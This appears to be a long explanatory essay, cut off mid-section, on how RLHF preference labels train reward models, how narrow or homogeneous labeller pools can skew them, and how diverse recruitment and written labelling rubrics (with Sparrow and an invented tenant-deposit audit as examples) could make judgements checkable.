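# Diverse labeller pools and transparent labelling rubrics as remedies for narrow preference data

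## How preference labels become a reward model, and what it means for one to be skewed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its answers. After pretraining, a language model continues text in ways that resemble its training data, whether or not the result helps anyone. To turn it into a chat assistant, developers need a signal of which answers are better, and many requests have no answer key. In RLHF, a person reads two or more answers to the same request and records which is best. A second model, the reward model, learns from these records to score any answer, and developers use these scores to train the chat model.

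A small number of labellers can influence a product with a very large number of users. If the people who compare answers are few, resemble one another, or give no reasons for their choices, the reward model may spread their tastes to all of its users. Researchers have proposed that developers recruit a more varied set of labellers and write down the criteria for judging an answer (a labelling rubric) so that others can check the judgements. How much either remedy can achieve depends on how comparisons become scores and on what it means for a reward model to be skewed.

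### From a prompt to a chat model

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the first model against the reward model. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats combining several people's judgements as a separate step. A finer division is more useful here. The figures below come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned with human feedback.

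1. Developers collect prompts, the requests that the model should learn to answer. The reward model's training set for InstructGPT held about 33,000. Customers who tried early versions of the model on a web page supplied most of them, and OpenAI's contractors wrote about a fifth. Some 96% of the data was in English.
2. A language model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, in this case between four and nine.
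3. A labeller, meaning a person whom the developer pays or recruits to judge answers, ranks the candidates. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs: a prompt, two candidate answers and a record of which one the labeller chose. Four answers give six pairs, and nine give 36.
4. Where several labellers have judged the same pair, the developer combines their choices by some rule, such as majority vote. This is aggregation. OpenAI mostly did without it, because for reasons of cost a single contractor labelled most comparisons.
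5. Developers train the reward model on the pairs. They start from an existing language model, the base model, and replace its last layer with one that puts out a single number.
6. The chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chat model towards answers with higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. No labeller takes part in this step.

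InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers, rated each one from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes for issues such as harmful advice or moral judgement. The reward model was trained only on the rankings, which are holistic judgements that record an overall preference without assessing each criterion separately.

Optimisation can turn a mild preference among labellers into a consistent pattern in the model's output. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an earlier project on summarising Reddit posts, for which the company hired about 80 contractors, who tended to prefer longer summaries. The tuned models ended up writing the longest summaries the set-up allowed, though nobody had asked for this. Length explained only a minority of the improvement. Controlling for it lowered the rate at which people preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones from 70% to 65%.

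### The Bradley–Terry formula

The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices labellers actually made become probable. For each preference pair the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

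$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that a labeller will choose A with probability 0.73. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a correction nearly three times as strong. When most labels on answers of this kind favour B, training raises B's score above A's.

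The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so a single score means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The loss also has no term for who made a choice or why, so a choice by a 25-year-old in Manila counts the same as one by a pensioner in Ohio. A group that labels nine tenths of the pairs therefore contributes nine tenths of the terms in the sum.

### The people behind InstructGPT

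OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small to stay in close contact with it. Nineteen of the contractors answered a later survey, which was voluntary and anonymous. Ten described themselves as Southeast Asian and six as white. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). About three quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or over. Roughly nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree. These figures give only a rough picture, because more than half of the pool did not reply and each respondent moves a percentage by about five points.

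The pool was narrow because of how labellers were selected, as well as because it was small. In a screening test, the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them in flagging sensitive text and in ranking answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on each. They also graded the answers candidates wrote to delicate prompts. Since the law kept them from hiring by demographic group, they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. Asking this tends to make the pool more varied, but the agreement tests tend to make it less so, because a candidate whose rankings differ from the researchers' is less likely to be hired, whatever the reason for the difference.

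Even so, the chosen labellers agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group from the same two suppliers, who had not been screened, agreed on 77.3%, so the screening does not seem to have made the labellers agree more.

The researchers also checked whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular labellers. They split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy in predicting labellers' choices was 72.4% for those who had supplied training data and 69.6% for those who had not. The small drop is evidence that the reward model had learned preferences its labellers shared. It provides little evidence about anyone else, because the people in the test group had come through the same suppliers and screening.

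OpenAI's researchers wrote that their procedure aligned InstructGPT to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and themselves, rather than to human values in any broader sense. They included their own preferences because they had written the instructions and answered labellers' questions about hard cases, and their customers' preferences because customers had supplied the prompts. Coyne distinguishes labellers who extend the designers' judgement from those who supply independent evidence or hold authority as representatives of the public, and reads InstructGPT as a case of the first.

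InstructGPT's narrow labeller pool was not unusual for its time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper on the Reddit summaries, includes a survey of 21 labellers, who were more likely to be white and American. In *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a model that answers questions using a web browser, 56 contractors supplied the data, but five of them provided about half of it. The number of labellers can therefore overstate the range of judgement in a dataset.

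### Labelling work since then

Little public information is available about the labellers behind newer models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their choices, found no further information from OpenAI about its labellers for GPT-4 and later work. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that little is known about who labels most reward datasets, although there is some documentation for open ones.

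The work has moved towards paid specialists. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, or roughly US$130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That sum covers training data in general, not only preference labels. Longreads, introducing a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, describes how lawyers, scientists and writers are recruited into precarious work that draws out one profession's expertise and then moves on to the next. A lawyer may well judge a contract better than a contractor without legal training would, but hiring by profession does not in itself widen a pool's range of ages, dialects or political views, and it may narrow the range of schooling.

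Preference labels also make up a smaller share of the training process than they did in 2022. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a longer sequence that includes training on demonstrations and on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, where people probably differ most. Some developers now use a language model instead of people to rank the answers. This costs far less, and Coyne calls it a major new trend.

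### Three things that researchers measure as skew

Here, a reward model is skewed if it systematically favours some groups' preferences or ways of speaking over others', relative to a stated population. Researchers have measured skew in three ways, and a reward model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

One approach measures how closely a reward model matches the opinions of different groups. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used seven openly available reward models to score every possible reply to a set of survey questions. The scores were then converted into percentages and compared with the replies of real people, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). If a model puts 80% on "yes" for a yes-or-no question and 60% of a group answers "yes", one version of the measure gives 0.8. The seven models' averages over many questions ranged from 0.73 to 0.93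 when compared with all respondents in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chat models whose participants reported their demographics.

Those figures measure distance from PRISM's participants, and distance from American adults or from a product's users could be quite different. Stanford HAI (2023), in a brief on language models rather than reward models, compared models with the American public and reported that those tuned with human feedback represented it less well than untuned ones. The brief also found a poor fit with people aged 65 and over. The absence of anyone that old among InstructGPT's survey respondents cannot fully explain this, because the brief reports the poor fit for language models in general.

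A reward model may also penalize a dialect or an identity, scoring an answer lower because of the variety of English it uses or the group it concerns, even when its content is equally good. *Rejected Dialects* investigates this for African American Language. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) compared average rewards across eight demographic groups and found statistically significant differences in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of groups, in every reward model it tested. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may be small, and a gap in averages can also come from differences in what the texts talk about. The varieties that need testing, and the weight each deserves, depend on the target population, so a model for users in Lagos needs different tests from a model for users in Chicago.

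The remaining measure is accuracy, or how often the reward model correctly predicts which answer a member of a given group will choose. *PAFO* (2026), which proposes a way to train fairer reward models, observes that a model trained on pooled data tends to learn the majority's preferences and serve smaller groups less well. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) computes accuracy for each country on PRISM, then again on only the pairs where that country's participants disagreed with a model of global preferences. The second figure is needed because a reward model can score fairly well for a country by correctly predicting the answers that nearly everyone prefers.

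A reward model's measured accuracy depends on how the groups in the test data are weighted. Suppose 90% of the test pairs come from a group whose choices the model predicts 75% of the time, and 10% come from a group whose choices it predicts 55% of the time. Its accuracy is 73% averaged over pairs, but 65% if each group counts equally. *P-GenRM* (2026), which sorts PRISM's participants into clusters of similar users, reports that its own reward model is 65.32% accurate over all samples and 65.21% accurate with clusters weighted equally. The small difference suggests that large clusters had no general advantage over small ones, although the model could still predict a particular cluster's choices poorly.

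None of the three measures determines which population should count. Ouyang and colleagues named several candidates: the organisation that trains the model, the customers who build products on it, the people who use those products, and the wider public the products affect. A reward model might fit OpenAI's customers of 2021 well and the world's adults poorly, so a claim that it is skewed can be tested only if it specifies the population used for comparison.

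### Where narrowness can enter

The labeller's choice is only one of the places where a reward model can pick up a narrow view. There are at least six:

- Prompts can come from a narrow circle, as they did when OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees, which tilted the group towards their networks.
- Candidate answers limit the choice, since a labeller cannot prefer a view that none of them expresses.
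- Labellers may be few or alike, or a handful of them may do most of the work.
- Instructions can favour one value over another: OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.
- Aggregation by majority vote discards the minority's choice, and a single label per pair hides the fact that anyone would have disagreed.
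- The base model brings tendencies from its own training text, which the preference pairs may not remove.

A more diverse labeller pool changes who does the labelling and affects any prompts the labellers write. A written rubric changes their instructions, and it can also provide separate verdicts to aggregate instead of one overall choice. Neither remedy changes the base model, and neither by itself changes the candidate answers, so a developer could adopt both and still end up with a skewed reward model.

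## What a diverse labeller pool is, and what it is for

A labeller pool can be diverse, representative or large without having the other two properties. Coyne calls a pool diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences between people, and representative if its make-up roughly matches that of the actual population. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) gives an example of a sample that is diverse but not representative. If 90% of software developers are white, a researcher who wants to know how white and non-white developers differ might select ten of each. The sample is deliberately unrepresentative so that the researcher can learn more about non-white developers than a proportional sample would reveal.

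A large labeller pool may not be diverse. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, notes that crowdsourcing makes large pools easier to assemble but doesn't ensure demographic diversity. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, are disproportionately white and young. Recruiting more people from the same source reduces random error but doesn't correct that imbalance.

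### How many labellers it takes to include a small group

Size still matters for small groups. Take a group that makes up 2% of a population, and a pool drawn at random from that population. Each labeller has a 98% chance of coming from outside the group, so the probability that a pool of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, contains none of its members is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

The probability of exactly one member is a further 36%, so about four in five such pools would contain one member or none. A developer would need 149 labellers for a 95% chance of including at least one member.

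Measuring the group's preferences takes many more. A random pool of 1,000 has about 20 members of the group. If the group is evenly split on some question, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 72%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 100 members, which means a random pool of 5,000 or a deliberate effort to recruit 100 people from the group. Finer categories make the problem worse. As Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, observe, an estimate for one combination of age, gender and religion may rest on far fewer people than an estimate for gender alone.

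Members of the group also have to see the items. If three random labellers judge each preference pair, members of the group will see only about 6% of pairs. Under majority vote, a member's choice decides the label only when the other two labellers disagree with each other. How much this matters depends on what the labellers are meant to do.

### Coyne's three roles

In Coyne's account, labellers may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may give evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may hold authority, so that their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, even if the developer disagrees. Their role affects how a developer should choose labellers, instruct them, check their work and combine their judgements.

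| Role | Selection | Instructions | Validation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would; removal of those who diverge too far | Refer to the designers' wishes, for example by asking which answer best fits company policy | Comparison with the designers' own labels, or agreement among labellers | A single verdict, such as the majority's, is usually enough |
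| Evidence about facts | People with expertise or first-hand knowledge | Ask labellers to draw on what they know | Agreement among labellers | A single verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who can judge the community's views well | Ask what most people would think | Neither agreement nor the designers' labels | The share of labellers on each side |
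| Authority | A random, representative pool | Ask what the system should be allowed to do | Neither agreement nor the designers' labels | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

A majority verdict suits factual questions because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and the figure rises as more labellers join. The gain shrinks when labellers share a blind spot and so make the same mistakes.

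When developers collect a community's views, they want to learn how opinion is divided. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, a majority label of "offensive" leaves out the other 40%. Low inter-annotator agreement does not indicate poor work here, because labellers who accurately represent a divided public will disagree. The wording of the question also matters. *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of fairness in content moderation, asked crowdworkers for both their own opinion and what they thought the average American would say, so that they would not mix the two.

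Authority is the least familiar of the roles. Coyne does not think a single contractor has any authority over a chatbot's behaviour, but a group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to let them decide. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. Coyne argues that even labellers whom a company hires and instructs can have authority over it, because a developer can set up a process and then keep out of it, just as governments create independent agencies that supervise those same governments.

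Developers can combine the roles of authority and evidence fairly well. People respect a jury's verdict, for example, both because it tends to be right and because its members were chosen at random. Authority does not combine well with extension, because selecting people for their agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority depends on.

### What variety contributes to each role

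If the labellers' role is to extend the designers' judgement, the pool does not need to be varied. Coyne expects such a pool to lean towards people who resemble the designers, and on this view that is not a defect. However, if the designers want to follow the community's judgement, they should choose labellers who know the community.

Variety is most useful when labellers give evidence about harms, because people in a particular situation can often anticipate harms that outsiders miss. The pool should therefore cover many situations, including uncommon ones. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, each of four raters gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. But they ranked the categories in nearly the same order, and four people are too few to show how general the pattern is. To gather evidence about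 harms, a developer should recruit more members of small groups than a proportional pool would include, since a random pool of 40 may well have no one from a given small group.

A pool meant to show what a community thinks must instead be representative of that community. If a group makes up 2% of the population, its 20 members in a pool of 1,000 are too few to show much about the group, but they give it roughly the right weight in an estimate for the whole population.

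In the authority role, labellers must be representative to be legitimate. No one elected them, and nobody outside the company has consented to their decisions, so their legitimacy depends on how the developer selected them. Diversity may also matter, because a minority too small to get a place in a proportionally representative pool may still deserve some influence.

Coyne recommends giving labellers different roles for different questions. Designers are entitled to their own preference on matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Judging whether a medicine dose is correct calls for evidence about facts, and judging whether a song lyric is offensive calls for evidence about a community's standards. Deciding whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election calls for authority, because even a refusal to answer raises a question of democratic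 legitimacy. Coyne therefore proposes separate labelling processes for separate qualities. This would cost more, and somebody would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward.

### Pools that defeat their own purpose

Coyne names three ways a labelling process can go wrong by mixing roles. One is "self-defeat", in which one part of the process undermines another. A developer might recruit labellers to reflect community standards and then remove those who disagree with the designers, or recruit people who know about different kinds of harm and then average their judgements. A mild case was OpenAI's screening of applicants for InstructGPT labelling, in which it looked for both knowledge of cultural groups and agreement with the researchers.

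Vague instructions cause "fragmentation". If a developer asks only whether an answer is harmless, some labellers will apply what they take to be company policy, others their own standards, and others the public's. Coyne suggests, but does not test, that this partly explains why labellers so often disagree. A study that Fleisig and colleagues describe gives this idea some support. People were less willing to judge that an outfit broke a dress code than to judge that it had the features the code prohibited.

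"Misattribution" occurs when a developer's public account of its process does not match what it actually does. A company could announce that it had deferred to a representative panel while keeping the power to overrule it. The panel would then appear partly responsible for a harmful answer, although responsibility remained with the company.

Dataset builders may want to remove dissenters because disagreement can also be a sign of carelessness. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. One remedy the paper describes is to include control items that nobody could reasonably disagree about. Labellers who fail these are probably careless, and those who pass them but dissent on other items probably disagree sincerely.

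### Which differences to recruit for

Country is an obvious characteristic to vary first in a labeller pool, but a pool that varied only by country would miss other differences between people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared the values of ten commercial language models with those of respondents to the European Social Survey. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in how closely the models' values matched theirs as 15 other characteristics combined. The models also matched some groups better than others, with notable differences by education, income, occupation and religion.

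A labeller's language can affect their labels even when a task looks factual. Fleisig and colleagues mention Venezuelan image labellers who seemed to make errors because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. They also report that ethnicity helps predict disagreement about hate speech, but gender and education do not.

The effect of politics varies with the question. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of social media posts about US elections, ideology had a fairly strong association with whether labellers marked a post as speculation (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1) and a very weak one with whether they marked it as a conspiracy theory (0.06).

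Experts also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated a model's responses, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from measurement error and from disagreement that followed different clinical schools of thought. If a developer hired three clinicians from the same school, their ratings would agree more, but the developer would learn less about how clinicians' judgments differ.

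Lived experience of a harm is harder to recruit for, because group membership is only a rough sign of it. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) used separate pools of African American and LGBTQ raters, along with a control pool of people from neither group. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared labellers with and without relevant lived experience. Those with it felt the material was more relevant to them but did not rate it as more harmful. Prompting labellers to draw on their own experience raised harm ratings in both groups, with a larger increase among those without relevant experience. Recruiting for lived experience may therefore achieve little unless the instructions invite labellers to draw on it.

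An experience does not always lead to the view a recruiter might expect. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) found that people who reported discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance in AI systems, but that liberals were more likely to do so.

### Recruiting the pool and assigning the work

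In random sampling, everyone in the population could be selected, and chance decides who is. In quota sampling, the recruiter fills a set number of places for each group without selecting people at random. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) ranks quotas above other non-random methods but below a good random sample. A quota fixes how many women are in the pool but not which women, and those who are easiest to recruit may be unusual in other ways. Random sampling needs a list of the population and people willing to take part, which developers seldom have. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) advises developers to define the target population, set quotas for its groups and recruit through several channels.

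Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, select labellers by combining quotas with a lottery, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They started with 1,394 labellers from an existing dataset and set quotas to match American adults on seven characteristics, including ethnicity, religion and age. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members, so nearly nine in ten labellers went unused. Only 56 of the 145 came from the American part of the dataset, which shows that a panel can closely match a country's demographics even when most of its members were recruited elsewhere. They also tried keeping all the labellers and weighting each by their chance of selection. Weighting avoids discarding data, but if a group has only three members, it also magnifies whatever is peculiar to those three.

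Developers with a fixed number of labels must then choose between labelling more items and collecting more labels per item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, describe three to five labels per item as common practice. For data used to compare two models, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that fewer items with as many as 100 labels each can give more reproducible results. Pandita and colleagues add that 20 labels from one strict person are not 20 independent opinions. When they accounted for this in a set of toxic comments, the number of labels needed to detect a difference between models rose from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. Both papers concern test data, and the balance may differ for training a reward model, which also benefits from many different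 prompts.

The amount that each person labels matters as well. In Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes, the median labeller completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Sana and colleagues correct for such differences by averaging the loss within each labeller before averaging across labellers:

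$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\ell_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labellers, $N_i$ is the number of pairs that labeller $i$ judged, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on the $j$-th of those pairs. Every labeller then has the same total weight, including one who judged only two pairs in a hurry.

Finally, a developer can release every individual label or only the aggregated result. Without the individual labels, nobody can later try a different aggregation rule. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) keeps individual ratings and links each one to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile of the participant. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for documenting labelling work, asks developers which perspectives they chose to privilege and whether the pool includes the communities that the data will affect. Linking labels to personal details carries a privacy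 risk, which is greatest for small groups, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that repeated requests for data can burden minorities who get little in return. These details can also be unreliable. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that some labellers in a large toxicity dataset gave conflicting details about themselves, such as two different age groups.

### Do demographic categories stand in for values?

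Critics of demographic recruitment object that people of the same age, sex and ethnicity can hold very different values. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no statistically significant relationship between labellers' demographic traits and their moral foundations, which a questionnaire measures as how much people care about things like harm, loyalty and purity. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that demographic differences only partly explain disagreement.

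*Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) measured how closely panels of 40 matched the pool of survey respondents they were drawn from. With a plain random draw, about 9% of an average panel would have had to change their answers for the panel to match the pool's level of concern about climate change. Quotas on seven demographic characteristics left this error almost unchanged, and adding a quota on political alignment barely helped. A quota on climate concern itself cut the error by about 62%.

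One reply is that categories have uses besides predicting opinions. Wu and Bodhwani defend using them to define and audit a population, but reject using them to assume what a group thinks. For example, a developer who records labellers' ages can check whether a reward model predicts older people's choices less accurately than younger people's, without assuming that older people think alike. Fleisig and colleagues add that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree.

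Developers can also choose their categories better. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset built from international values surveys, measured how much of the variation in people's answers each characteristic explained, weighed this against practical difficulty, and chose sex, age and education within each country. Quotas on attitudes would be more direct, but a developer would have to know in advance which attitudes matter, and preference data covers many topics. The objection therefore applies mainly to quotas meant to capture opinion. A large random sample reproduces the population's spread of values without anyone having to choose categories.

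### Do crowdworkers resemble the groups they are meant to represent?

People who sign up for paid online tasks may differ from others in their demographic group, and some may not belong to the group at all. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults. The survey included trap questions, such as whether the respondent had ever visited the International Space Station, and 18% answered yes to at least one. Respondents who described themselves as Hispanic were 22 percentage points more likely to fail than non-Hispanic white respondents, and those who gave their age as under 30 also failed unusually often. Mercer attributes this to insincere respondents often claiming to belong to these groups.

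Pew Research Center found in 2023 that errors in opt-in surveys were nearly twice as large for young people and Hispanic people as for the population overall. Researchers particularly want respondents from these groups, so people who claim to belong to one may get more paid work. A labelling project that reserves places for scarce groups would create the same incentive.

Screening out respondents who failed the trap questions helped somewhat, reducing the share with unusable written answers from 12% to 7%. But matching respondents to voter records removed mostly genuine people and slightly increased error. Recruiting people at random offline largely avoids the problem.

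Jakesch and colleagues offer some reassurance about crowdworkers who answer in good faith. They compared 607 crowdworkers with 516 people from a sample matched to the US census, after removing inattentive participants from both. Both groups most often chose safety, privacy and performance as important values for AI, although the crowdworkers were less inclined to put performance above fairness. These averages over broad values don't show whether, for example, older crowdworkers resemble older Americans in general. People running a labelling project have more chances to notice insincere answers than those running a single survey, because they see each labeller's work on many items.

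## How a written rubric makes a preference judgement checkable

A preference pair records which answer a labeller chose, but not whether they chose it because it was more accurate, more polite or longer. A labeller who weighed both answers and one who picked the longer text without reading it can leave identical records, so someone who later doubts the label has nothing to check it against. Some of these unrecorded reasons are poor ones. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which labellers sometimes favoured assertive or grammatical answers over truthful ones.

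A labelling rubric breaks the choice into parts. The labeller gives a verdict on each criterion, each criterion has a weight, and a rule combines the two into a score. In the simplest version, the verdict $v_k(x)$ is 1 if answer $x$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and the score is a weighted sum:

$$S(x) = \sum_k w_k\, v_k(x)$$

The answer with the higher weighted sum wins, and anyone who has the verdicts and weights can recompute it. Many rubrics list criteria without weights, and labellers then give one overall score. The list may help labellers think, but an outsider cannot recompute the score because labellers don't record how they weighted the criteria.

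### Imposing a standard or asking for a view

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive written instructions, which ask every labeller to apply one stated belief, from descriptive ones, which ask for the labeller's own beliefs. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive instructions, while a researcher who wants to know how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive ones. In Coyne's terms, prescriptive instructions suit labellers who extend the designers' judgement, and descriptive ones suit a pool meant to show what a community thinks.

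If the instructions are prescriptive, disagreement between labellers shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the developer should find out which. Disagreement under descriptive instructions may only reflect a divided public. Röttger and colleagues warn that if a developer chooses neither kind, the labels won't provide a consistent standard or a usable survey of opinion. Anthropic came close to choosing neither in its early work. Coyne recounts that the company let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but also ran a chat channel where they could discuss hard cases.

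A short definition is not enough to make labellers apply the same standard. Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.78 among those given full guidelines, 0.20 among those asked for their personal feelings, and 0.15 among those given only a brief definition of hate speech.

With prescriptive guidelines, people can read the belief behind the labels and object to it. The guidelines do not make that belief fair, and they may omit the views of groups that had no part in writing them. Labellers also still have to use their own judgement because no guideline covers every case, so Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied pool of labellers even when the aim is to apply a single standard.

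### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind made an early attempt to collect judgements one rule at a time. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web to support its answers. They wrote 23 rules for it, including "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". They drew on earlier research about harmful language and consulted a lawyer on the rules about legal, medical and financial advice. Each rule was short, and a rater could understand it without reading the others.

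Raters did two jobs. In one, they picked the best of several candidate answers, as in ordinary preference labelling. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it did. DeepMind trained a separate reward model on each kind of data. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule, so a developer can see which rule lowered an answer's score.

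The two models' scores still had to be combined. When Sparrow chose among eight candidate answers, it multiplied a term for preference by the geometric mean of the rule scores, where each rule score $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the answer follows rule $i$:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Suppose there are ten rules, and an answer certainly follows nine of them but has only a 1% chance of following the tenth. An ordinary average gives 0.90, and the geometric mean gives 0.63. With the geometric mean, following the other rules does less to offset one serious breach. DeepMind used the ordinary average during reinforcement learning. The same verdicts can produce different rewards depending on how they are averaged, so an auditor needs the averaging method as well as the list of rules.

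Specific rules changed what raters looked for. When asked to provoke any harmful statement, they seldom tried to elicit financial advice, even though the instructions listed it as a harm. They also agreed more about whether an answer broke any of the specific harm rules than about whether it broke one general rule against harm (0.53 against 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance). But the general rule was useful too, because raters using it found at least 19 conversations with harms that none of the specific rules covered.

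Glaese and colleagues point out that developers who collect a separate judgement for each rule can later change how much each rule counts. With holistic judgements, each labeller has already made that trade-off, and changing it means labelling the data again.

Sparrow also shows that such rules can miss bias that appears only across many answers, because a rule against stereotypes applies to one conversation at a time. A chatbot that hardly ever mentions women when asked about notable scientists could follow the rule in every answer and still be biased overall. In one test with ambiguous questions about people from different social groups, reinforcement learning raised the average stereotype score from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is even-handed and 1 is always stereotyped. Anyone checking a reward model for skew therefore needs to look at many answers together, as well as at the verdict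 on each.

### An invented example of an audit

In an invented example, a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord. The rubric has three criteria: the answer states the law correctly, gives the tenant a next step, and warns that the rules vary by place. Answer A is correct and tells the tenant to send a written demand, but gives no warning. Answer B is correct and gives the warning, but its only advice is to "talk to the landlord". Four labellers judge the pair.

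| Labeller | Weights (law, next step, warning) | Criteria that A meets | Criteria that B meets | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3, 2, 1 | law, next step | law, warning | 5 | 4 | A |
| Ben | 3, 1, 2 | law, next step | law, warning | 4 | 5 | B |
| Cleo | 3, 2, 1 | law, next step | law, warning | 5 | 4 | A |
| Dan | 3, 2, 1 | law, next step | law, next step, warning | 5 | 6 | B |

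Ordinary preference data would show two votes for each answer, but the rubric shows that the two disagreements have different causes. Ada and Ben agree on all six verdicts but disagree about whether a next step matters more than a warning. Cleo and Dan give the criteria the same weights but read one of them differently, because Dan counts "talk to the landlord" as a next step and Cleo does not.

An auditor can first recompute each label from the verdicts and weights. If Ada's scores favoured A but she chose B, she either made a mistake or was swayed by something outside the rubric. This check works only if labellers record an overall choice themselves, rather than having the formula calculate it.

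The auditor can then look for the source of each dispute. A clearer definition of "next step" would settle the one between Cleo and Dan, but not the one between Ada and Ben, who understand the criteria but weigh them differently. The developer could impose a weighting, but that would mean taking a side. If the labellers are there to represent a community, the developer should instead find out how many people share each view.

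Finally, the auditor can remove a criterion and see whether the ranking changes. Without the warning, Ada, Ben and Cleo all prefer A, and Dan's scores are tied at 5. Without the next step, all four prefer B. The criterion about the law has the largest weight, but removing it changes nobody's choice because both answers meet it. A large weight in a published rubric is therefore a poor guide to how often that criterion decides the outcome, which the auditor can learn only from verdicts on real answers.

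### What has to be on record, and who can read it

An audit like this depends on records that ordinary preference datasets rarely contain:

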